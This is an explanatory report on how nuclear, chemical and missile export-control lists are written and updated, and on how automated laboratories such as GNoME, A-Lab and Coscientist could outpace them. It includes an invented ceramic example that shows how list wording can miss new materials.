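# Nonproliferation controls and AI systems that design and make sensitive materials

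## What are nonproliferation controls, and what is an automated discovery-to-production pipeline?

Nonproliferation controls are rules that governments use to try to keep weapons-related materials, equipment and knowledge away from people who would misuse them. Most of these rules regulate trade. Governments agree on a control list of items that need an export licence, and a firm applying for a licence must tell officials what it is selling, to whom and for what use. Outright bans are rare because many listed items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons-related uses. For example, a pump built for a pharmaceutical plant may work just as well in a chemical weapons plant.

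A material is sensitive if governments restrict its transfer or production because it could be used in weapons. Nuclear-relevant materials include nuclear material, such as enriched uranium, and non-nuclear materials that governments control because they are used in nuclear equipment, such as heavy water for reactors. Energetic materials are explosives, propellants and pyrotechnics, which store chemical energy and release it quickly.

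Automated discovery-to-production pipelines are much newer than nonproliferation controls. A pipeline links software and machines to start from a desired property, work out a design and a synthesis plan, and make a sample or product. Researchers have built large parts of such systems for batteries, catalysts and drugs. In *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications, Tobias and Wahab (2025) class the laboratories at the centre of these systems as a dual-use technology in their own right.

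### The bodies that write the lists

The first nuclear list clarifies a phrase in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article III.2, a state may supply a country without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment and material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, only if the nuclear material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty does not specify which equipment the phrase covers, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974 to decide, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. The Zangger Committee (2026), which now has 39 members, still revises the list. Its members call it the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers safeguards.

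The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in 1975, the year after India's first nuclear test, and has 48 participating governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). It keeps its own trigger list and a second list of dual-use items. Its lists also cover technology, meaning technical information, while the Zangger Committee's list covers only material and equipment. The group describes its work as a complement to safeguards, in which inspectors verify that a country has not diverted the nuclear material it declared. Export controls act earlier, by keeping material and equipment from anyone who would misuse them.

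Three more bodies deal with other weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has 35 partner countries and focuses on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with related equipment, software and technology. The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons and has 43 participants, according to *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, a paper on export controls by Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025). According to the group's *Activities* page, it covers 89 chemicals from which weapons can be made, certain pathogens and other biological agents, and dual-use equipment with its related technology. The fifth body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods more broadly. Its 42 states control everything on a munitions list of 22 main entries and on a dual-use list whose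 first category is special materials, according to its *About Us* page.

None of these bodies can grant or refuse a licence. The Zangger Committee's founders decided that its decisions would not bind its members, the Australia Group's *Introduction* disclaims any legally binding obligation, and the MTCR leaves every licensing decision to the partner concerned. An entry agreed in one of these forums binds exporters only when a government writes it into national rules, which each government does at its own pace. The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes changes to its lists every year and sends a consolidated version to the IAEA every three years, and each government chooses which of the two to act on. The European Union combines all the regimes' lists in a single regulation. In the United States, the Commerce, State, Treasury and Energy departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission share the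 work, according to *Export Controls*, an explainer from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL).

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds every country. It requires states to outlaw the making, acquiring or trafficking of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors such as terrorist groups. States must also run effective controls on exports, transit and end users, with penalties for violations. The controls apply to "related materials", which the resolution defines as materials, equipment and technology that treaties, multilateral arrangements or national lists already cover. A new material that none of these cover would fall outside the definition, even if it had an obvious weapons use. The ban on non-state actors making the weapon would still apply. The resolution does not cover conventional explosives.

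Governments can control more than listed goods in two ways. A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item when its suspected end use is a weapon. The MTCR has obliged its partners to have one since 2003. In the European case that Brockmann and colleagues examine, the control applies only if the exporter knows of the possible weapons use or hears of it from the licensing authority. Governments can also control intangible transfers, in which software or know-how travels by network, speech or training without any shipment of goods. PNNL reminds its staff that they can export by e-mail, by voice message or by attending a conference. Under the US deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country also counts as an export.

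These controls all start with either a name on a list or a doubt about a customer. Capability screening, a more recent idea, checks what a requested design or experiment could do, whether or not it is listed.

### A pipeline, stage by stage

The stages are easiest to follow in a system that makes something harmless. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that searches for solid electrolytes, which carry lithium ions in next-generation batteries in place of the liquid in today's cells. The materials it works with spoil in moist air, so the robots work inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled cabinet.

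The human researchers required the new material to conduct lithium ions above a certain threshold and form one particular crystal structure, and they limited the search to 19 metals.

Software agents, programs in which a large language model works through a task in several steps, proposed the candidate designs. All of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, with different instructions. One agent looked for samples with unexpected results, formed a hypothesis about the cause and designed an experiment to test it. Another identified trends in the whole data set and applied them to untried compositions. After the 289th sample, the researchers added a statistical model that shortlisted 40 promising, unexplored compositions for the second agent to choose from.

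The next step is the synthesis plan, which can be short for a powder made in a furnace. The agents supplied the parameters the robots needed, and in two of the three agent designs a fixed rule of thumb set the temperature. Organic molecules usually need more planning, because a chemist has to work backwards from the molecule to ingredients that a supplier sells. Tobias and Wahab describe an IBM system, RoboRXN, that uses machine-learning models to generate this plan and passes it to automated equipment.

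The next step is buying the ingredients, which software can also do. *AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery*, a review of the field, describes a chemistry agent of the ChemCrow type. Given a desired product and some safety constraints by a user, the agent searches reaction databases, orders reagents and books time on the instruments. Purchasing is the first stage of a pipeline that involves an outside company, which can ask questions or decline the order.

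In Berkeley, two robot arms and five workstations handle robotic execution. They weigh out powders, mix them, heat them, grind the product and prepare it for X-ray analysis. Heating takes most of a day and holds up everything else. Mistakes matter more during execution than at the design stage. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) contrasts a false statement in a text, which is undesirable, with a wrong command to a laboratory, which can break equipment or create a hazard.

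In the Berkeley laboratory, a person still seals each X-ray sample under plastic film before it goes to an instrument outside the cabinet, and the conductivity test is only partly automated. Fei and colleagues say that full automation was technically feasible but that they decided against it because of cost, robustness and flexibility. Manual steps in a pipeline therefore do not always reflect a technical limit.

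The results then go back to the agents as text, and the next cycle begins. Over 352 samples, the number of compositions that met both targets rose from one of the first 75 that the agents proposed (1.33%) to four of the last 75 (5.33%). This shows the loop working, but with so few successes, it is weak evidence for how fast such a loop improves.

The Berkeley system, like most laboratories of this kind, does not cover the last stage, scale-up from a few grams in a crucible to a factory's output. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) puts the usual time from a laboratory discovery to a commercial product at 10 to 20 years, and presents automated laboratories as a way to shorten it. They most directly affect the search for a material and the early work on how to make it. Production engineering, supply contracts and plant construction are separate problems.

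### Self-driving and cloud laboratories

The Berkeley system is a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses, runs and interprets experiments in repeated cycles. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use remotely as a service. They send in their experiments as code and get back data and sometimes physical samples. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* distinguishes the two by whether the customer picks the next experiment, as in a cloud laboratory, or a machine-learning system does, as in a self-driving one. But Brockmann and colleagues found no generally accepted definition of either term, and some writers treat them as synonyms.

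A laboratory can also be both. In a 2024 protein-engineering project that Tobias and Wahab discuss, a university group's software agent designed new enzymes and issued the commands, while robots did the bench work at Strateos, a commercial cloud laboratory that has since closed its public service. Tobias and Wahab put the starting price of a cloud subscription at about $50,000 a month, compared with roughly $800,000 to equip a laboratory. Most hobbyists could not afford the subscription, but a government or a well-funded front company could.

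### Two assumptions behind the controls

Export controls work best when a physical item must move and skilled people are scarce. Anyone building a weapon will eventually need a material or machine from somewhere else, and a licensing or customs officer can stop it on the way. Making a difficult material also takes tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing. Written instructions do not fully convey this skill, so a beginner with a stolen document would still lack some of what is needed.

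Neither assumption ever held completely, which is why governments control intangible transfers. *Why nuclear export controls must keep pace with emerging technologies*, an essay from the Pakistani think tank CISS, argues that nuclear export controls have had real success over decades, but that digital tools now strain their traditional emphasis on physical exports. An automated pipeline adds to that strain, though unevenly.

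The first three stages produce a target, a candidate and a synthesis plan, which are all files, so nothing physical has to move. Even the laboratory work can happen in a different country from the software that directs it. Tobias and Wahab describe a project in which groups in five countries worked together to improve a liquid battery electrolyte. Simulations ran in Britain and Germany, experiments took place in the German city of Ulm, and the optimising software ran in Denmark. Border checks on goods would catch little in such a project.

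Purchasing involves physical items again, because ingredients have to reach the robots. The first assumption holds here as long as the list covers what the design requires. If the software proposes a material that no list includes, only the catch-all control remains, and it applies only when there is a reason for suspicion.

Robotic execution weakens both assumptions. The customer of a foreign cloud laboratory imports no equipment, may use the provider's own stock of chemicals, and may want only the data. Skill in carrying out experiments also matters less. *Self-Driving Labs*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts a graduate student who reads a paper and tries to repeat the experiment by hand with software that executes the procedure through robot arms. The commentary rightly counts this as a gain in reproducibility, but it also means that someone can get a result without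 a trained person doing the experiment. Brockmann and colleagues note, however, that cloud-laboratory users still need bench experience to define an experiment's objectives properly and to see where it is likely to fail.

Both assumptions seem most likely to hold at scale-up, which takes large equipment, large quantities and engineers who have done it before. Brockmann and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone could use a cloud laboratory for military-scale production without being detected, and they expect any misuse to be limited to development and testing. Their judgement concerns chemical and biological agents. For nuclear-relevant and energetic materials, it is an open question at which stage of a pipeline a controlled item no longer has to cross a border, and at which stage the scarce expert no longer has to be present.

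## How does a control list decide what it catches?

Whether a new material needs an export licence depends first on the wording of a list. For nuclear trade, that wording goes back to Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Part (a) covers "source material", meaning natural or depleted uranium and thorium, and "special fissionable material", meaning plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Suppliers had little to argue about in these definitions, because a laboratory can establish whether a sample is uranium and how enriched it is.

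Part (b) covers equipment and other material "especially designed or prepared". It is much harder to apply, because both reactors and dairies contain pumps, tubes and steel vessels.

### From a treaty phrase to a trigger list

The founders of the Zangger Committee dealt with the problem by writing a list. In 1972 they agreed on two memoranda, one for each part of the article, and the IAEA published them in September 1974. The memorandum on equipment sets out broad categories, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and an annex describes the individual items in each. The safeguards apply to nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium rather than to the equipment itself. Before a government approves the export of a listed item to a country without nuclear weapons that has not joined the treaty, it must satisfy itself that safeguards will cover any nuclear material the item helps to produce,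 process or use.

The annex also describes features that officials can check. The current version, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), covers pumps especially designed or prepared to circulate a reactor's primary coolant. According to an explanatory note, such pumps may have elaborate seals against leakage or be certified to a nuclear-grade engineering standard. A dairy pump would normally have neither feature. Officials still need to use judgement in borderline cases, but they can base it on drawings and certificates.

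The annex has grown as the committee has caught up with industry. In 1984 the members added detail on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, to reflect a decade of technical development. The largest expansion of the enrichment section came in 1994, when they added equipment for several other methods, including some that use lasers. They added a section on uranium conversion in 2000. Member states had also pressed for such updates at the treaty's review conferences. In 1985 they agreed that improvements to the list should take account of advances in technology.

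### Technology and the dual-use list

A list built on Article III.2 has two large gaps. Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, speaking for the chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, pointed out that the article does not cover technology, such as the design information for a reactor, or dual-use goods. The group filled the first gap by extending its own trigger list to technology. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), the supplier's conditions apply to listed items "or related technology". (When a design file counts as an export is a separate legal question, which a later section takes up.)

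The second gap stayed open until 1992. The group published its guidelines in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991. Its own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), attributes the change to evidence that emerged in the early 1990s. A member of the treaty had bought unlisted dual-use items and used them to build items on the list. The document does not name the country, but the description fits Iraq. Redrafting the trigger list could not have solved this, because a machine tool that makes car parts is not "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work, even if it is useful there.

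The group therefore adopted a second list in Warsaw in 1992, for dual-use equipment, materials and technology. It began with about 65 items, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide by VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification.

The two lists carry different conditions. A country without nuclear weapons can normally receive a trigger-list item only if it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities, a rule the group also adopted in 1992. Its government must give formal assurances. For a dual-use item, the supplier should obtain a statement of the item's intended use and location, and an assurance that it will not be used in nuclear explosives or an unsafeguarded fuel cycle.

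The two lists are also drafted differently, which matters for newly invented items. The group describes its trigger list as "illustrative". Its examples come under a general test, whether an item is "especially designed or prepared", so the list can cover an item that nobody had thought of when the list was written. The dual-use list is "definitive". Its entries are deliberately narrow and cover only items that the group considers "significant" and "controllable". An item that fits none of the descriptions is not on that list, even if it would serve the same purpose as one that does.

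### Name, purpose and performance

The simplest kind of entry names a substance, such as thorium on the trigger list. One chemical compound can have several names, so the US rules in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* apply to chemicals with the same structural formula as a listed one, whatever the seller calls them. The registry numbers that chemists use to identify compounds serve only as an aid, because different forms of one listed chemical can have different numbers. This kind of entry works well against relabelling but doesn't cover molecules with new structures.

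Other entries depend on what the maker intended the item for. Nuclear lists use the phrase "especially designed or prepared", and military lists use a similar one, "specially designed". Drafters often add exclusions to keep harmless goods out. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), for example, controls certain smooth-bore weapons but excludes those specially designed for slaughtering farm animals or for seismic testing.

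How exclusive the purpose has to be is disputed. The missile regime has used a narrow definition, under which equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. Hart, an export compliance director, noted in comments on the US definition that an American appeals court had dismissed the missile regime's version as "not relevant" in *Lachman*. The choice of definition matters a great deal for materials, because very few have only one conceivable use.

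A third approach is to set a measurable threshold. The trigger list's entry for nuclear-grade graphite has limits for purity and density. The purity limit applies to the combined neutron absorption of all the impurities rather than to particular ones. The exporter converts each impurity into the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons, using its atomic mass and a measure of how readily its atoms capture neutrons, and then adds up the results. Because the entry is based on how the graphite would behave in a reactor, graphite purified by a new method would still be controlled if it met the limits.

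Most entries combine these methods. The graphite entry applies only to quantities above one kilogram and only if the graphite is for use in a nuclear reactor, which the exporting government has to determine. The entry does not cover identical graphite for a steelworks.

### An invented entry and an invented material

Suppose some governments want to control the ceramic lining of a Morrow chamber, a machine that exists only in this example. It has one use in a weapons programme and several in ordinary industry. The best lining so far is velorite, an equally imaginary ceramic. The governments consider three possible entries:

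- Velorite, in any form.
- Linings especially designed or prepared for a Morrow chamber.
- Ceramics that lose 2 millimetres or less in a 1,000-hour wear test and have a density below 4.0 grams per cubic centimetre, in quantities above 25 kilograms.

An automated laboratory then makes a new ceramic, so far known only as Sample 214. A firm wants to export 30 kilograms of it.

| Property | Limit in the entry | Velorite | Sample 214 |
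|---|---|---|---|
| Wear in 1,000 hours | 2.0 mm or less | 1.8 mm | 0.9 mm |
| Density | below 4.0 g/cm³ | 3.7 g/cm³ | 4.2 g/cm³ |
| Quantity | above 25 kg | n/a | 30 kg |

The entry that names velorite will not cover Sample 214 until the governments add it, which they can do only after they learn that it exists.

The entry based on design purpose could apply as soon as the ceramic is made, depending on why the firm made it. The entry applies if the firm asked its software for a better chamber lining and cut the pieces to fit, but not if it wanted hard-wearing floor tiles for a glassworks and arrived at the same ceramic. Two shipments of identical composition could therefore have different legal status. Evidence of that purpose would be in the drawings, the order book and, with an automated pipeline, the target someone entered at the start.

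The performance entry misses Sample 214 because the new ceramic is slightly too dense, even though it wears half as fast as velorite and would probably make a better lining. The drafters included a density limit because every good lining they knew of was light, and the limit kept ordinary floor tiles off the list. If the ceramic's density had been 3.9, the entry would have covered it immediately, without an amendment and without any official knowing it existed.

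The governments could delete the density limit. The list would then cover Sample 214, but also, say, forty brands of commercial tile, whose makers would all have to apply for licences. The list is also hard to apply to a new material, because nobody can tell whether it meets the threshold until someone runs the wear test. The test takes about six weeks, and a firm that sells floor tiles may never have run it.

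### When a catch-all control applies

Sample 214 now falls outside the list, unless the firm designed it as a lining. A catch-all control might still require a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added such a control to its guidelines in 2004. Under the dual-use guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), national law should require authorisation for unlisted items that "are or may be intended", in whole or in part, for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity". This includes research, design, manufacture and testing, for components as well as complete devices.

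The catch-all in that text is narrower in one respect, though, than the controls on listed goods. Suppliers should refuse to supply a listed item to an unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activity, such as an enrichment plant that inspectors cannot enter, but the catch-all paragraph covers only explosive activity. Another paragraph lets governments go further by applying the guidelines to other significant items.

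A catch-all control depends on how someone intends to use a material, not on the material's properties, and it applies only if someone else learns of that intention. Under the guidelines, each country's licensing practice determines who must know what, and how certain they must be. In the European system described earlier, the exporter must either know about the weapons use or hear of it from the licensing authority.

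In the invented case, suppose that the 30 kilograms are for a trading company with no connection to glassmaking. If the government knows that the company buys for a weapons programme, it can inform the exporter, and the sale then needs a licence. Otherwise, the exporter's only warning sign is the unusual customer, and the exporter may not even know that its floor tile would work in a Morrow chamber. Experts have already established that a listed item matters, so officials can concentrate on the buyer, but with a new material somebody has to recognise both what the buyer wants and what the material can do.

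Members of the group may also be less likely to learn of one another's catch-all refusals. Since 1992 they have had a procedure for notifying one another when they refuse to export a listed dual-use item, and other members are not supposed to approve the same transfer without first consulting the government that refused it. For catch-all refusals, the 2019 guidelines only encourage members to share information.

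### Why governments still prefer lists

Replacing the lists with a rule that controlled anything that could help a weapons programme would be unworkable for most exporters. A firm can check a product's data sheet against a threshold in an afternoon, but it cannot work out every use that a foreign engineer might find for a ceramic.

Lists also allow most trade to continue. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says it aims to permit as much legitimate trade as possible and to reduce the licensing burden on governments and industry where it can. According to its history, suppliers have refused listed items to few members of the treaty, and almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. The group is not a neutral judge of its own record, but this pattern of refusals would be surprising if the lists were very broad. Countries outside the group have complained that suppliers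 use the controls to keep nuclear technology from them. A published list does not settle that dispute, but it lets those countries see which goods are controlled.

Enforcement depends on precise wording too. Without a shared description of an item, one government could not tell whether another had already refused to export the same thing. Prosecutors also need a text they can hold a defendant to. In 2019 the suppliers changed the unit of mass in their entry for mass spectrometers, instruments that sort atoms and molecules by mass, to close a possible legal loophole. The old unit was outdated and less strictly defined. Another provision covers uncontrolled products that contain a controlled component. The sale should still be controlled if that component is the principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it.

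Because the wording is so precise, an unforeseen item can fall just outside it, as Sample 214 did. Governments then have to change the text.

### How the lists change

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has a technical experts group, set up in 2013, which considers whether to add or delete entries, whether thresholds have become obsolete and whether the lists account for emerging technology. It works on questions referred by the NSG's Consultative Group. Members make the final decision by consensus at the annual plenary meeting, so any one of the 48 governments can hold up a change. The NSG has no permanent secretariat to move proposals forward.

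The group's consolidated text comes out every three years. The IAEA published the latest version on 21 April 2026, and it includes the decisions made in 2023, 2024 and 2025. A government that waits for this version instead of acting on the annual notices could start work on a 2023 decision nearly three years after helping to make it.

In its presentation to the treaty's 2026 review conference, the group highlighted one change from 2025, to the entry for turboexpanders, which are machines that cool a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. The members lowered the entry's range of outlet temperatures to match those at which the machines run, and they added helium to the gases it covers. This sensible correction to an entry for a familiar machine shows that a threshold can stop matching industrial practice even when no one has invented anything new.

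The Zangger Committee's amendment of November 2025 went somewhat further. The list's section on heavy water plants had described two production processes, and the members added three more for producing or upgrading heavy water, plus an entry for the equipment that goes with them. They deleted a type of infrared analyser because the ones that heavy water plants use are not especially designed or prepared for that work. They also clarified that exports of deuterium (the heavy form of hydrogen) and heavy water are controlled only if they are for use in a nuclear reactor. The committee had last amended its list in February 2020.

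Between 2010 and 2013 the suppliers carried out a larger overhaul, reviewing both of their lists from end to end and agreeing 54 amendments. Countries then have to write such changes into national law, which can take years. In its discussion paper *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations*, Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, was still seeking comments on adopting the results about two years after the review ended. In the United States, a single rule carried out changes that the group had agreed in June 2019 and June 2022, according to *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, so the older changes had waited at least three years.

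Britain updates its list in batches. *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025), a notice from the government's Export Control Joint Unit, announced amendments to six entries to reflect the suppliers' decisions. The same batch revised the technical thresholds for chips suited to training AI.

A new edition of the European Union's control list can omit recent changes to the suppliers' text. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) came out on 14 November 2025 and is directly binding in every member state. But the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) dates the suppliers' text behind it to July 2024, so the list does not include the later turboexpander correction.

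These delays matter less for most of what the lists cover. Reactors and centrifuges rest on physics that has not changed, and the "especially designed or prepared" test can apply to a new component as soon as someone makes it. The delays matter most for dual-use materials that perform well and were developed for innocent purposes, like Sample 214. No entry covers such a material until an official learns what it can do, 48 governments agree on a description and each writes it into law, and until then control depends on someone having doubts about the customer.

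## What can automated laboratories design and make today?

Real materials rarely go from the laboratory to a 30-kilogram shipment as easily as Sample 214 did in the invented example. Someone has to predict that a material can exist, make a small sample, learn to make it to the same quality every time, and then produce it in quantity. Announcements about AI and new materials often don't distinguish between these four steps. As of late 2026, software does much of the predicting, and robots make samples of some kinds of material. There is far less evidence of automated systems making a new material reliably or in quantity.

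Three *Nature* papers from late 2023 are still the usual reference points. They describe a system that predicts crystals, a robotic laboratory that tries to make them, and a language model that plans and runs chemistry experiments.

### GNoME and the prediction of crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME searches for inorganic crystals that should be stable. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how it generated more than a billion candidates by replacing some of the elements in known crystals. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy. The most promising candidates go through a slower physics calculation, and the results become training data for the next round. The share of the network's selections that passed this calculation rose from less than 6% at the start to more than 80% after six rounds.

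A crystal counts as stable here if it has less energy than any mixture of other known compounds it could break down into. Finding a new crystal can therefore mean that an older one no longer counts as stable. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases, and 381,000 of them were still stable when also compared with one another. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals by the same measure.

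GNoME did all of this work by computation. Its starting data ended in March 2021, and 736 of its structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. These matches are the best evidence that the crystals can exist, and they are a fair test of the method, but GNoME did not lead anyone to make those 736 crystals.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) called DeepMind's work an exciting advance but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They drew ten entries at random from the published database and found a known counterpart for each. They also counted about 18,000 entries containing radioactive elements such as actinium and promethium, and doubted that these could be considered potential materials. Silicon Republic reported that a DeepMind spokesperson had told The Register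 the company stood by "all claims" in its paper.

Most of the mismatches came from the way GNoME arranges atoms. If a crystal contains two similar metals, GNoME tends to give each its own set of positions. In crystals made in a furnace, the two metals usually share positions at random, which crystallographers call disorder. The calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero and leaves out entropy, which favours mixing, so a known disordered compound can appear to be a new, ordered one.

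Ten entries are a small sample, and later estimates of how common the problem is differ widely. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, trained a classifier on measured crystals and reached 90% accuracy on crystals it had not seen. It labelled 80 to 84% of GNoME's entries as likely to be disordered, compared with 35% of the measured crystals. They warn that the estimate is quite uncertain because GNoME's combinations of elements are unlike those in the training data. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) instead searched experimental records for a known disordered parent of each crystal, and found one for only 0.73% of a GNoME sample. But the paper treats that figure as a lower bound and attributes it to gaps in the records, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

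The same problem came up with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystals with requested properties. Its developers had one compound made in a laboratory as a demonstration. According to *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), researchers who reanalyzed the result argued that the compound belonged to a known family of disordered materials.

Jakob and colleagues point out that even when a material is disordered, the ordered version in a database can give a rough idea of its properties. But predicted stability is a poor guide to performance, which is the criterion in many control-list entries. Finding out what a crystal might be good for takes further work. Merchant and colleagues did some of this work for batteries, and identified 528 candidates that might conduct lithium ions well. GNoME also leaves out whole classes of material, including polymers, glasses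 and composites.

### A-Lab and the making of samples

The A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, tries to make predicted crystals. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the laboratory, which was built for inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Powders are hard for robots to handle because they vary in density, hardness and how easily they flow. The laboratory works in open air, so the researchers chose only targets they expected to be stable in air.

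For each target, one model searches the scientific literature for similar compounds and suggests up to five recipes based on how they were made. A second model picks the temperature. Robot arms then move the sample through mixing, heating and grinding, and on to an X-ray instrument. Each crystal scatters X-rays in its own pattern, and software compares the measured pattern with the one the target should give. If the target makes up half of the product or less, another algorithm infers which unwanted reactions interfered and suggests different ingredients.

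The original paper reported that the laboratory made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, which the corrected version changes to 36 from 57. Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked, but the laboratory could try several for each target. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 compounds. The algorithm for improving failed recipes raised the yield of nine targets, six of which had yielded nothing at first.

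Most of the 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow. When the researchers reground some of these samples by hand and heated them further, they obtained two more targets. Both steps are standard practice for chemists, but the algorithm could not choose them.

Chemists quickly objected on social media that some of the compounds were not new, according to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, then examined all 43 claimed products, including the two that people had finished by hand. They concluded that none was new and that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

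Leeman and colleagues' main technical complaint concerned the X-ray analysis. The software adjusts a model of the target crystal until its calculated pattern resembles the measured one. With enough adjustable parts, a wrong model can fit too. They argue that anyone claiming a new material must also show that known materials do not explain the pattern equally well. In many cases, they thought a mixture of known compounds did. Some of this checking could have been automated. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials space* describes a method that compares the geometry of crystals. Within seconds, the method searched the main database of measured crystals and found close matches for all 43 products. Two of the products were already in the database with the same composition.

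Szymanski and colleagues conceded part of this in an *Author Correction* that *Nature* published in 2026. They explained that they had used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the results. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining successes and was inconclusive for the other four.

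The correction does not settle every disagreement, partly because the two sides count successes differently. The A-Lab team accepts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues may consider the same sample a known compound under a new name. The claim that the laboratory discovered dozens of materials has not held up, but the more modest claim that it could often make a compound it had no recipe for within a few attempts has.

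Making new materials and making known ones are separate capabilities for export controls. A list of named substances falls behind only when a material is really new, and the A-Lab provides little evidence of making such materials. Making a known compound without a chemist who has made it before bears more on the second assumption behind the controls, that skilled people are scarce. A later section covers how far this applies to weapons-related work.

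### Coscientist and the planning of chemistry

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system built on OpenAI's general-purpose language model GPT-4. The model had four commands, for searching the web, running code, reading equipment manuals and starting an experiment. A user typed a request in ordinary English, and the model decided which commands to use and in what order.

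The researchers set it six kinds of task. In one, it had to plan the synthesis of seven common compounds. With web access, it earned the top score for aspirin and three others, but only the minimum passing score for ibuprofen. Without web access, every model they tested got ibuprofen wrong.

In the main demonstration, Coscientist was asked to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms. The researchers supplied a plate of stock solutions and a robot that measures out liquids. The software looked up the reactions, chose suitable ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's instructions. When it got one command wrong, it consulted the manual and corrected the error. Chemical analysis showed that both products had formed. People carried the plates between instruments but made none of the decisions.

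Coscientist also wrote code for Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial laboratory whose own programming language was new to GPT-4. That experiment, a routine analysis of a caffeine sample, was much simpler, and an air bubble entered the instrument with the liquid. Coscientist carried out the joining reactions with a robot on the researchers' own bench, but some later accounts merge the two demonstrations and place those reactions in a cloud laboratory.

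Nobody disputed the identity of Coscientist's products as they did the A-Lab's, because Coscientist made two familiar compounds that could be compared with reference samples. The demonstration was limited, though, because the chemistry was already on the internet. About half of the pages the software retrieved while planning the reactions came from Wikipedia.

### Laboratories and programmes since 2025

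Tobias and Wahab (2025) review self-driving laboratories in chemistry, materials science and biology. Many of these are specialised. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* that the first generation had a narrow scope, used equipment that did not work together and relied on rules written by people. They hope for a second generation without these limits.

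In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap sponsored by the US Department of Energy, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) assess how much of that has arrived. They find that equipment from different makers now works together better, but most of the other hopes remain unfulfilled. They also scored 14 milestones they had set a year earlier for connecting automated laboratories. They judged none fully achieved, six partly achieved and seven still open, and they rewrote the remaining one because the technology had changed.

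The roadmap also reports that, as of July 2026, there was no verified case of an AI agent making a new discovery and confirming it by experiment without help. Among the closest candidates were agents that proposed antibody fragments against the COVID-19 virus and new uses for existing drugs. Laboratory tests supported these proposals, but people chose the problems and did the bench work. The A-Lab did its own bench work, but chemists disputed its discoveries. Other agents completed the whole cycle alone, but only in computational research.

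*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, with forming hypotheses, testing them physically and discovering new scientific knowledge on its own. Ross King, who wrote the paper, led the work on Adam. His disagreement with the roadmap is probably about scope, since Adam worked on one narrow problem with background knowledge that people had encoded for it, while the roadmap covers more general agents. Full automation of a narrow scientific task is still older than today's language models.

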